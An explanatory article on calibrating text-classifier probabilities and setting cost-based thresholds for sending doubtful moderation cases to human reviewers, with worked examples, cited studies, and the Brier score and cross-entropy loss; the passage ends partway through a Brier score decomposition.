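# Calibrated classifier probabilities for sending hard cases to human reviewers: Platt scaling, the Brier score and cross-entropy loss

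## What a calibrated probability is and why a review queue needs one

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories. Some classifiers filter spam, while others screen posts for threats or find relevant papers in a legal archive. A binary classifier has two categories, positive and negative. It computes a raw score for each document, which is higher the more the document resembles the positive examples in its training data.

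Many organisations let a classifier decide only the clear documents and send the doubtful ones to a review queue, where an expert decides them. To run the queue, an organisation needs to know how often documents with a given score are positive. A calibrated probability gives that frequency. For example, about 30% of the documents with a calibrated probability of 0.3 are positive. Few classifiers produce calibrated probabilities on their own. Calibration converts their scores into such probabilities, using documents that experts have already labelled.

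### Three outcomes and their costs

Suppose a messaging service screens 10,000 messages a week for a rare violation, such as attempted fraud. A message counts as positive if an expert applying the written rule would label it a violation. If 200 of the 10,000 messages are positive, the base rate, or share of positive messages, is 2%.

The service can pass a message, act on it (by removing it, for instance) or send it to review. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, frames the moderation of toxic comments the same way, with the options leave, remove and escalate and a cost attached to each. In the invented service a missed violation costs 20, a wrongful action 5 and a review 1:

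| | Message breaks the rule | Message is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 0 |
| Act | 0 | 5 |
| Review | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row assumes that reviewers are always right. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes the same assumption, which separates the effect of the thresholds from that of human error. Real reviewers make mistakes, so a working queue has to allow for them.

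### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Write X for a document from the stream, Y for its expert label (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and p(X) for the probability that the classifier gives it. The probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p that occurs,

P(Y = 1 | p(X) = p) = p.

If a classifier is calibrated, a share p of the documents it gives probability p are positive. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and quote the UK Met Office's explanation. Over a long run of days with an 80% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 80% of them, so one dry day doesn't make the forecast wrong.

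Calibration is a property of groups of messages, so nobody can check it on one message, and two calibrated classifiers can give the same message different probabilities. A crude classifier may put the message in a large group where 2% of messages are violations, and a better one may put it in a small group where 60% are. Both figures are correct for their groups.

The simplest calibrated forecaster gives every message the base rate. Here, all 10,000 messages get a probability of 0.02, which is calibrated because 2% of them are violations. If the service then labels every message harmless, its accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 98%. But the forecaster can't help sort messages, because it gives them all the same probability. Passing everything would cost 4,000 a week (200 misses at 20 each), reviewing everything 10,000, and acting on everything 49,000. Passing everything is therefore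 the least costly option, even though it catches no fraud.

This forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well scores rank positive documents above negative ones. Only the order of the scores matters, not their numerical values. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive document ranks above a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is no better than random ranking and 1 is perfect.

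Suppose a classifier gives 0.51 to each of the 200 violations and 0.49 to each of the other 9,800 messages. Its discrimination is perfect, and so is its accuracy with a cut-off at 0.50. But its calibration is very poor, because every message scored 0.51 is a violation and no message scored 0.49 is. If the service treated these scores as probabilities, it would estimate the expected cost for each message as about 10 for passing it, about 2.5 for acting on it and 1 for reviewing it. It would therefore send all 10,000 messages to its reviewers, at a cost of 10,000 a week, even though the classifier had already separated the violations from the other messages.

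Somebody would notice this and set the cut-off at 0.50. With enough labelled messages, a service can search for good cut-offs on the raw scores, and this works for one fixed set of costs. But Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the service has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the mix of classes change. Calibrated probabilities work with any set of costs. If reviewers become scarce and the price of a review doubles, the service can recalculate its cut-offs without new labels.

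In real systems too, a model with better calibration can be worse at discrimination. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error (0.127), which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual rate of correct answers. It also missed 54% of the harmful items. When the less confident half of its decisions went to review, about 25% of the remaining half were still wrong. Gemma-2-9B had a larger calibration error (0.168), but the same procedure left only 8% of its automatic decisions wrong.

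Hu also fitted a one-parameter correction to each of six general-purpose models, which reduced their calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. The correction changed neither the labels nor the ranking of items by confidence. Bad calibration is therefore often easy to repair after training, but this kind of correction cannot fix bad discrimination, which is harder to repair.

A review queue needs the probability that a message is a violation, which can differ from the model's confidence in its chosen label. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026), like much work on language models, defines calibration by that confidence: among predictions with confidence p, a share p should be correct. Suppose 100 messages get a violation probability of 0.9 and 70 of them are violations, while 200 messages get 0.1 and none are. The model has a confidence of 0.9 in all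 300 labels and 270 are correct, so it is calibrated by this definition. But 30 of the 100 messages at 0.9 are not violations, where the stated probability implies 10, so acting on that group gives an average loss of 1.5 per message instead of 0.5.

### Why raw scores are often not probabilities

Some classifiers produce scores that can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so the scores cannot be read as probabilities. A support vector machine (SVM), long a standard tool for classifying text, finds a boundary between the two classes and scores each document by its signed distance from that boundary, which may be −3 or 1.7. A higher positive score usually means that the document is more likely to be positive, but a reader cannot tell from a score of 1.7 alone whether such documents are positive 70% or 99% of the time.

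Naive Bayes, another old method, does give numbers between 0 and 1. It starts from the base rate and multiplies in the evidence of each word as though words occurred independently, which they don't. Suppose a stock phrase of five words is four times as common in fraudulent messages as in others, and its words never appear apart. At a base rate of 2%, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98. The phrase raises them to 8 to 98, a probability of about 0.075. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 once for each of the five words, which gives a probability of about 0.95.

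Longer documents contain more such repetition. Bennett's 2000 Carnegie Mellon University technical report, *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes’ Posterior Estimates*, gave evidence that naive Bayes probabilities move towards 0 or 1 exponentially with document length. The labels can still be correct, because a label depends only on which side of the cut-off the probability falls. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, start from the observation that naive Bayes classifies surprisingly well in many domains where its independence assumption clearly fails. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

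According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), the simple neural networks of the early 2000s typically gave well-calibrated probabilities in two-class tasks. By 2017, researchers were finding that much larger networks did not, and that calibration got worse as the error rate fell. Early language models such as BERT were better calibrated than those larger networks, but still not well calibrated. Later text-generating models were often overconfident, meaning their probabilities were too close to 0 and 1. All six general-purpose models in Hu's comparison were overconfident.

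Yadav tested a cheap commercial model that its vendor promotes for its calibrated decisions. On 142,658 public comments, the model ranked toxicity fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. But when it assigned a probability of 0.97 that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of human raters had called the comment toxic. The gap may partly reflect raters' disagreement about values in cases where an expert applying a written rule would reach a firm verdict. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by disagreement alone, and a service should check the 0.97 against its own labels before acting on it automatically.

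The opposite fault, underconfidence, pushes probabilities towards the middle. Experts then spend their time on messages that the classifier could have handled alone, and this damage is less visible.

Even a vendor's calibrated scores need checking. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced scores that more accurately represent the probability that content violates "the relevant policies". But a messaging service has its own rule and traffic, and a probability that is accurate for one rule and one set of messages may be wrong for another. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Moderation*, suggests using the scores for routing and human-review queues, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration as the underlying model changes.

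### What one wrong probability costs

Suppose the invented service's classifier gives a message a probability of 0.85. If that probability were right, acting would be a mistake 15% of the time and would cost 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 on average. A review costs 1, so the service acts.

Suppose only 60% of the messages with this score are violations. Acting on one is then a mistake 40% of the time and has an expected cost of 0.4 × 5 = 2, twice the cost of a review. With 100 such messages a week, the service wrongly removes 40 at a total cost of 200, whereas reviewing all of them would cost 100. Reviewers won't discover the error because they never see the messages on which the service has already acted, so only complaints or a deliberate check of automatic decisions would reveal it.

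### From rain forecasts to text

Meteorologists faced this problem first. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck published a table that grouped 123 rain forecasts by stated probability and showed how often it rained in each group. For example, it rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%.

Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could improve their marks by gaming the scoring system instead of stating what they believed. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that rewards honest probabilities, now known as the Brier score. In the paper's sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times, so a forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another would have done best to forecast the base rate, 0.3, every time. Brier added that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not make forecasts useful, and that the most useful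 ones generally lie near 0 or 1. Based on a longer series of 85 forecasts, Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale, which amounts to recalibration.

Platt (1999) argues that a classifier should output a calibrated probability so that later steps can use it. Standard SVMs do not, so Platt fits a two-parameter logistic curve that maps an SVM's scores to probabilities without changing the SVM itself. This method, called Platt scaling, also works on the scores of other classifiers.

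Meanwhile, builders of text filters were separating doubtful cases without probabilities. In September 2002, developers of SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, compared cut-offs in the mailing list thread *Central Limit Theorem*. With a cut-off of 2.6 on the filter's own scale, it marked 44,764 of 45,000 legitimate messages as certain and classified all of them correctly. It marked the other 236 as unsure and got 37 of those wrong, about 16%. With a cut-off of 2.5, it marked one spam message as certainly legitimate. The split worked very well, but the developers had to find the cut-off by trial, and they could not work out from it what to change if losing a message became more harmful.

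*Using Asymmetric Distributions to Improve Text Classifier Probability Estimates* (Bennett, 2003) argues for using probabilities in text classification. With a probability for each document, a system can minimise costs that the user chooses at decision time, whereas a fixed cut-off has one set of costs built in. Bennett also observed that scores often behave differently for documents that are extremely irrelevant, obviously relevant or "hard to discriminate", and review queues are meant for the last group.

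The builder of a review queue first works out the costs, because they determine which probabilities deserve a reviewer's time. The builder then needs a measure of how good the probabilities are, usually the Brier score or cross-entropy loss, and classifier scores for labelled messages that were not used in training, which cross-validation can supply. The next step is to fit Platt's curve to those scores, or another map if that curve has the wrong shape. The builder sets thresholds only after this, an order that *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* also advises, and has to check that they work on freshly labelled messages before the queue goes live. The checking has to continue for as long as the queue runs, because the messages change.

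## Deciding which cases go to a reviewer

To minimize its total expected cost, the service can choose the option with the lowest expected cost for each message. Let p be the calibrated probability that the message is a violation. With the costs set out earlier, passing the message has an expected cost of 20p, acting on it has an expected cost of 5(1 − p), and sending it to a reviewer who is always right costs 1.

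Passing is cheaper than a review when 20p < 1, which means p below 0.05. Acting is cheaper than a review when 5(1 − p) < 1, which means p above 0.80. The messages in between go to a reviewer, and this range is the review band. With other costs, the service should

- pass if p < C_review / C_miss
- act if p > 1 − C_review / C_wrongful
- review otherwise.

The rule comes from work on pattern recognition with a reject option, which lets a machine decline to classify a doubtful pattern. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, with a penalty of 1 for every error and c for every rejection. The classifier then rejects a case when the probability p lies between c and 1 − c, for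 example between 0.2 and 0.8 when c is 0.2.

Chow's band is centred on 0.5 because both kinds of error count equally. In the messaging service, a miss counts four times as much as a wrongful action, so the band is shifted towards lower probabilities. A message with a probability of 0.06 goes to a reviewer even though it is almost certainly harmless, while the service removes a message at 0.82 without review. A borderline case is one where an automatic decision would have a high expected loss, whether or not the odds are even.

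Passing and acting cost the same when 20p = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 0.20. Both then cost 4, and no other probability makes the better automatic option so expensive. A review therefore has to cost less than 4 to be worthwhile for any message. In general the band exists only if

C_review < (C_miss × C_wrongful) / (C_miss + C_wrongful).

If the price of a review rises from 1 to 2, the band shrinks to 0.10 to 0.60. At a price of 3, it runs from 0.15 to 0.40. At 4, it disappears, leaving a single cut-off at 0.20.

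### One week's messages

Suppose the classifier sorts a week's 10,000 messages into five groups with calibrated probabilities:

| Probability | Messages | Violations | Expected cost of the better automatic option, per message | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9,000 | 18 | 0.04 | Pass |
| 0.01 | 700 | 7 | 0.20 | Pass |
| 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 4.00 | Review |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 2.00 | Review |
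| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 0.25 | Act |

The reviewers see 200 messages, so coverage, the share settled automatically, is 98%. The service misses 25 violations and wrongly removes 5 messages. The week's costs are 500 for misses, 25 for wrongful removals and 200 for reviews, or 725 in all. With the best single cut-off and no reviewers, the service would miss 45 violations and wrongly remove 45 messages, at a cost of 1,125.

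The 200 reviews therefore prevent errors that would cost 600, or 3 per review. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) derives a break-even price this way, dividing the error costs avoided by the share of cases reviewed. Because this price is an average, some reviews can cost more than they save. If a review cost 2.50, the queue as a whole would still save money, but the service would lose 0.50 on each message at 0.60.

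The rule also needs probabilities that take enough different values. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applied the same reasoning to robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty was 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. One way to estimate the probabilities was to query a language model ten times and count its answers, but the answers were often unanimous, so many different instructions got the same probability. In two of six model configurations, a robot relying on these counts alone never executed a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem.

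### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers wrongly clear 10% of the violations they see and wrongly remove 10% of the harmless messages. A review still costs 1, but the expected cost of the reviewer's errors comes on top:

1 + 0.1 × 20p + 0.1 × 5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 1.5p.

Passing costs as much as review when 20p = 1.5 + 1.5p, which puts the lower threshold at a p of about 0.081. Acting costs as much as review when 5 − 5p = 1.5 + 1.5p, which puts the upper threshold at about 0.538.

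The band has narrowed from 0.05–0.80 to 0.081–0.538. The upper threshold moves much further than the lower one because a reviewer may let a probable violation through, at a cost of 20. At p = 0.60, acting costs 2 and a review now costs 2.4. In the example week, the service should therefore act on the 100 messages at 0.60 and review only the 100 at 0.20. The week then costs 905, compared with 945 under the old thresholds.

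If reviewers clear a share a of violations and remove a share b of harmless messages, the thresholds are

- lower: (C_review + b × C_wrongful) / ((1 − a) × C_miss + b × C_wrongful)
- upper: ((1 − b) × C_wrongful − C_review) / ((1 − b) × C_wrongful + a × C_miss).

Derner gives an equivalent pair of formulas from Yao's theory of three-way decisions, which works with any table of losses for accepting, deferring and rejecting.

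Reviewers can also be too unreliable to consult. At p = 0.20, a reviewer with the same error rate e on both kinds of message has an expected cost of 1 + 8e, and the automatic options cost 4. Once e exceeds 37.5%, a review has a higher expected cost than the better automatic option for every message.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, sending the patient home and ordering a test that is sometimes wrong. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for this choice. The doctor rules out the disease without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one. These thresholds depend on the test's accuracy, just as the thresholds for sending a case to a reviewer depend on the reviewer's accuracy.

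### Two meanings of a middling probability

Reviewers err more often on some messages than on others, and the classifier's probability alone doesn't show which ones. Suppose the classifier gives 0.5 to two messages. The first reads "use the new account instead", and the classifier sees only that text. A reviewer can open the conversation, check whether the recipient knows the sender and determine whether the message is fraud. The second is an aggressive sales pitch, and experts who have read the whole conversation still disagree on whether the written rule on fraud covers it.

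In the first case the reviewer has information that the classifier lacks. Acting on the message without review would cost 2.5 on average, and a reliable review costs 1, so the review saves 1.5 on average. Giving the classifier the missing information may also be possible, and would reduce the number of such cases.

In the second case, more reading won't help. Suppose a panel has the final say on such messages and a single reviewer agrees with it only half the time. The expected cost of that review is 1 + 0.5 × 20 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 7.25, almost three times the cost of acting. The service would do better to send the message to the panel, or to clarify the rule so that similar messages are easier to decide in future.

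An organisation can also decide that the reviewer's verdict is final, and therefore correct by definition. Yadav treats escalation as this kind of transfer of authority. Even then, reviewing a comment that splits raters evenly may not lower the expected penalty. With that study's penalties of 5 for a miss, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for an escalation, removing a comment that half the raters call toxic has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as escalating it.

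The confidence of the commercial model that Yadav tested had almost no correlation with disagreement among raters (−0.04), and it was often very high for sarcastic comments on which raters disagreed. Yadav then used the model's answers to six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, and measured how uncertain those answers were. This measure identified the most contested quarter of comments with an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.46 for the model's own confidence. On hate-speech data from another platform, the measure's AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. A service that wants to know where its experts disagree should therefore have several of them label the same sample of messages.

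### A fixed number of reviews

Many organisations cannot put a price on a review, but they know how many reviews their staff can do. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) studies rules for this situation, which limit the error rate or the coverage instead of assigning a cost to each rejection. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow derived the best rules for both a capped rejection rate and a fixed cost per rejection in 1957.

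With a perfect reviewer, each review prevents an expected error cost of min(20p, 5(1 − p)), the expected cost of the better automatic option. If the staff can do only 100 reviews in the example week, the service should send them the messages with the highest values of this amount. These are the 100 messages at p = 0.20, and reviewing them prevents an expected error cost of 400. If the service instead chose the messages closest to 0.5, the staff would review those at 0.60 and prevent only 200.

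When the number of reviews is capped, the service still sends reviewers the messages that fall between two thresholds. It can assign a hypothetical penalty to each review and raise it until the staff can handle all the messages in that band. For example, a penalty of 3 gives a band from 0.15 to 0.40, which contains exactly 100 messages.

Yadav compared ways of ranking comments for review, scoring each by a summary of its cost across different review budgets (lower is better). Ranking by the expected cost of the automatic decision scored 0.505, and choosing comments at random scored 0.546. Choosing those with a calibrated probability nearest 0.5 scored 0.554, slightly worse than random. The costs assigned to errors put the cut-off between leaving and removing a comment at about 0.17, so automatic decisions had the highest expected cost near that probability.

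Reviewing the cases with probabilities nearest 0.5 is right if the aim is accuracy. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* shows that the value of a review is min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the case is positive. This value peaks at 0.5. According to the same paper, the range of probabilities to review moves if the aim is a high F1 score, a common measure that combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positives found). The best cut-off for F1 is half the F1 score it achieves, so it is never above 0.5.

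The framework takes a review budget and searches for the best pair of thresholds. Its main objective is to maximise the expected number of positives found by the classifier or a reviewer, and wrongful actions don't reduce that number. For example, removing all 10,000 messages in the messaging service would find all 200 violations without any reviews. The paper also allows a cost-weighted objective, which a service with costs like these needs.

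#### Cases that reviewers can do something about

Reviews also differ in what they achieve. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI-generated answers by

(risk of error × repairability × impact) / cost of review.

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers contained planted errors, and the budget allowed reviews of 20%, or 144 answers. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by the full formula left 60.0%. Both were at or near the minimum, because 144 reviews can catch at most 40% of the 360 errors. But many of the errors that the risk ranking caught had no clear correction. Its queue contained about 43 repairable errors, compared with about 102 for the full formula. After repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected under the risk ranking and 71.6%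 under the full formula.

The size of this gain depends on the test's assumptions. The researchers set the repairability ratings by hand, and raising the inputs to those ratings by 0.2 removed the advantage. Fixed rules, not people, decided which errors a review would repair. The full formula also worsened severity-weighted exposure, from 0.549 to 0.668, because some of the most serious errors were hard to repair and so ranked low.

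In the invented service, a reviewer can usually repair an error just by making the right decision, so repairability matters less than impact and review time. A suspicious message to 500 people should be reviewed before an equally suspicious message to one person, and a long conversation takes longer to read than a single line. When review times differ, the service can rank messages by the expected saving per minute of review. Park and colleagues note that this ranking is only an approximation, since choosing the best set of unequal tasks for a fixed amount of time is a knapsack problem.

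#### Comparing people with the classifier

The same review budget can prevent more errors if the organisation also estimates where its reviewers do better than the classifier. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied retinal photographs that doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. They ranked the photographs by expected human error minus expected algorithmic error, and gave the algorithm those on which it had the greatest advantage. The doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%. The best division of photographs between them reduced the rate to about 3.5%.

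The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs. Part of the gain came from leaving these to the algorithm so that more doctors could look at each of the others. People can therefore be worth consulting even when they are less accurate than the classifier on average, provided they are given the right cases. Predicting human and algorithmic error separately was a better way to choose those cases than using the algorithm's uncertainty alone.

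### Learning to defer

The methods so far apply a rule to the probabilities from a classifier that has already been trained. In learning to defer, a developer trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, using examples of the expert's past decisions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces joint training to papers by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016, and the use of a human expert's decisions to Madras and colleagues in 2018.

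Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add one output to the classifier, meaning "defer". On every training document, the classifier incurs a loss for giving the correct label a low probability. If the expert also labelled that document correctly, it incurs a further loss for giving "defer" a low probability. If M is the expert's label, a classifier that minimises this loss with unlimited data and flexibility defers when

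max over y of P(Y = y | X) ≤ P(M = Y | X).

The rule sends a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. This version weights all errors equally, but the method also allows different weights.

Joint training helps most when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and an expert who is always right about one of them. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the expert's group to the expert and fit only the other. In 200 similar simulations, the joint method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a method that compares separately estimated confidences.

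The advantage was much smaller on real text. On 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, the joint method was 92.91% accurate and the confidence comparison was 92.42% accurate. The difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and the expert was simulated, so this result is a weak reason to replace a text classifier that already works.

The same experiment showed that a system can be unfair even when its reviewer is fair. The researchers measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged when they were in African-American English than when they were not. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for one simulated expert, but it rose to 0.449 when the confidence comparison divided the tweets between them. Anyone judging a review queue should therefore measure errors for the whole system, including the cases that never reach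 a person.

Joint training also ties the classifier to particular reviewers, so it may need retraining when the reviewers change. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) distinguishes joint training from two-stage methods, which keep an existing classifier fixed and learn only when to defer. Two-stage methods suit an organisation that buys its classifier from a vendor. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) extends the fixed-classifier approach to a system that learns while it runs and whose experts may be overloaded.

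*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that training with earlier loss functions could fail to find a good linear classifier and deferral rule, even when a pair that made no errors existed. Researchers have since proposed losses that avoid this failure, including some for systems with several experts.

### Whether a ranking is enough

All the thresholds above assume calibrated probabilities, but some builders of moderation systems argue that a good ranking is enough. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, describe a language model that the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu uses to judge whether accounts are risky, benign or borderline. To find as many risky accounts as possible, the platform uses the lowest cut-off that keeps precision at 95% or more, and measures recall there.

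Platt scaling reduced calibration error in two models tested on 1,000 accounts, from 0.128 to 0.038 in one and from 0.176 to 0.029 in the other. Recall at 95% precision did not change. The model with the larger calibration error before scaling had the better recall, 71.3% against 56.2%.

Recall is unchanged because Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the order of the scores. The same accounts stay above any given cut-off, and only the cut-off's numerical value changes. Applying Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold a case falls on, not its exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, a system that acts above 0.8 makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96.

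Thresholds found directly from a ranking may work better than Chow's rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cites studies in which they did so on real data. Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real classifier provides, whereas choosing thresholds on labelled cases can partly make up for errors in the probabilities.

So the objection holds for an organisation with one classifier, stable costs and enough labelled cases to find its cut-offs. Xiaohongshu's test had plenty of risky accounts, 596 out of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 from the invented service would contain about 20 violations, too few to locate a cut-off very precisely. Calibration also needs labelled violations, but the same fitted curve can be used with every set of costs.

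Calibrated probabilities matter most when costs differ from message to message. If a missed fraud costs 200 when the message asks for a large payment, the lower threshold for such messages is 1/200, or 0.005, while for ordinary messages it remains 0.05. At a probability of 0.03, the service should review the payment request and pass the ordinary message. With only a ranking, the service would have to search for a separate threshold for each level of cost, and would need enough labelled violations each time.

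A ranking is also not enough when several classifiers feed one queue. If the service has one classifier for English and another for Spanish, a score of 2 might mean a probability of 0.30 from the first and 0.05 from the second. Calibration leaves the order within each language unchanged, but it can change the order of the combined queue and therefore which messages the reviewers see.

Managers may also want to know the effect of a new threshold before they adopt it. They can use the raw scores to count the messages between two cut-offs, but not the violations below them. With calibrated probabilities, the expected number of misses is the sum of the probabilities of the messages that the service passes. In the example week, that sum is 9,000 × 0.002 + 700 × 0.01 = 25. If the service passed the messages at 0.20 instead of reviewing them, it could expect 45 misses and 100 fewer reviews.

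Even with one classifier and one set of costs, a ranking isn't enough to decide how to narrow the review band when staff numbers fall. The service must choose how much to take from each end, but the order of the scores doesn't show whether passing one more message at the bottom would have a higher expected cost than acting on one more at the top. Raw scores can still give the right answer by luck. In Yadav's test, sending the comments with raw scores nearest 0.5 to review worked as well as ranking them by expected cost. The model was so overconfident that a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a calibrated value of 0.24, which was near the best cut-off for those costs.

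## Measuring probabilities with the Brier score and cross-entropy loss

The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.80 give the lowest cost only if the probabilities near them are right. Since nobody can check a probability on a single message, the Brier score and cross-entropy loss compare each probability with the expert's label, 1 or 0, and average the results over many messages. Lower values are better for both.

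For n messages with probabilities pᵢ and labels yᵢ, the formulas are

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

cross-entropy loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

In the second formula, only one of the two terms counts for each message. A violation adds −ln p, and a harmless message adds −ln(1 − p). The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Many papers call this measure log loss, and developers usually minimise it when they train a neural network or fit a Platt curve.

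Papers use two versions of the Brier score. Silva Filho and colleagues use Brier's original definition, which adds up the squared errors for both classes and runs from 0 to 2. The version above is half of that and runs from 0 to 1. Scores from different papers can be compared directly only if the papers use the same version.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose a message has a true probability q of being a violation, and the classifier states p. The expected Brier score is

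q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. The expected cross-entropy loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope as p changes is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. Statisticians call a measure strictly proper if only the true probability gives the best expected value.

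Some natural-looking measures fail this test. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the mean absolute error as an example. If q is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while stating 0 gives only 0.30. A team that chose its classifier by mean absolute error would prefer one that rounded 0.3 down to 0, and the service would then let through messages that have a 30% chance of being violations.

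Two strictly proper measures can disagree about which of two wrong probabilities is worse. As the equation above shows, an error of a given size adds the same amount to the expected Brier score whatever the value of q and whichever direction the error takes. Hoessly discusses an example where the true probability is 0.1, one model outputs 0 and another outputs 0.25. The Brier score favours the model that outputs 0, with an expected score of 0.1000 against 0.1125 for the other. But that model would do more damage in the messaging service, because it would pass the message at an expected cost of 2, while the other would send it to a reviewer at a cost of 1. Cross-entropy reverses the order, with an expected loss of about 0.40 for the model that outputs 0.25 and an infinite loss for the model that outputs 0.

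### Confident mistakes

The two measures differ most on confident mistakes. If a message is harmless, a high probability of violation costs the classifier this much:

| Probability given to a harmless message | Brier score | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.640 | 1.609 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.908 |

The figures are the same for a violation that gets a probability of 0.2, 0.01 or 0.001. When the wrong outcome gets 0.99, the Brier score is already close to its maximum of 1, so greater overconfidence hardly changes it. Cross-entropy rises by 2.303 every time the probability given to the true outcome falls by a factor of ten.

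The most worrying mistakes for a review queue are confident misses, where the classifier gives a violation a very low probability. If it gives one violation a probability of 0.04 and another 0.001, the service passes both without review, and each costs 20. Lowering the threshold a little would send the first to a reviewer, but catching the second would mean reviewing almost the whole stream. Their Brier scores are similar, at 0.922 and 0.998, but their cross-entropy losses are further apart, at 3.2 and 6.9.

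Cross-entropy is therefore better at revealing a kind of fraud that the classifier doesn't recognise at all. Even so, one violation given a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.0007 to the average over 10,000 messages, so it helps to read the messages with the largest individual losses as well as checking the average. Some of them will be labelling mistakes, because a harmless message that an expert accidentally labelled as a violation produces the same large loss.

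*Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (Tabacof and Costabello, 2019) reports a case in which the two measures diverge. It tested models that estimate whether statements in a database are true, on data where half the statements were. Before calibration, the HolE model had a Brier score of 0.474 and the ComplEx model had 0.490. That difference looks small, but their cross-entropy losses were 2.731 and 6.061. Both models did far worse than predicting 0.5 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. After Platt scaling, the models' losses were 0.663 and 0.674, so nearly all of the gap in loss had come from extreme probabilities rather than from a difference in how well the models separated true statements from false ones.

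If a classifier gives a probability of exactly 0 to even one violation, its average cross-entropy loss is infinite, however good its other probabilities are. Software avoids this by clipping probabilities, which moves 0 and 1 slightly inwards to a fixed limit. A violation given a probability of 0 adds 9.2 to the total loss if the probability is clipped to 0.0001, and 34.5 if it is clipped to 10⁻¹⁵. When comparing classifiers, an evaluator should therefore use one limit for all of them and report it. A few thousand labelled messages can't distinguish a rate of 0.0001 from zero, so there is little reason to allow more extreme probabilities.

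### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A single figure doesn't tell the builder of a queue whether to recalibrate the scores or look for a better classifier. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts that do. Take 100 labelled documents on which a classifier uses only two probabilities:

| Probability given | Documents | Positive | Observed frequency |
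|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |

In all, 16 of the 100 are positive, so the base rate is 0.16. The three parts are

- uncertainty: 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.1344
- resolution: 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.16)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.16)² = 0.0484
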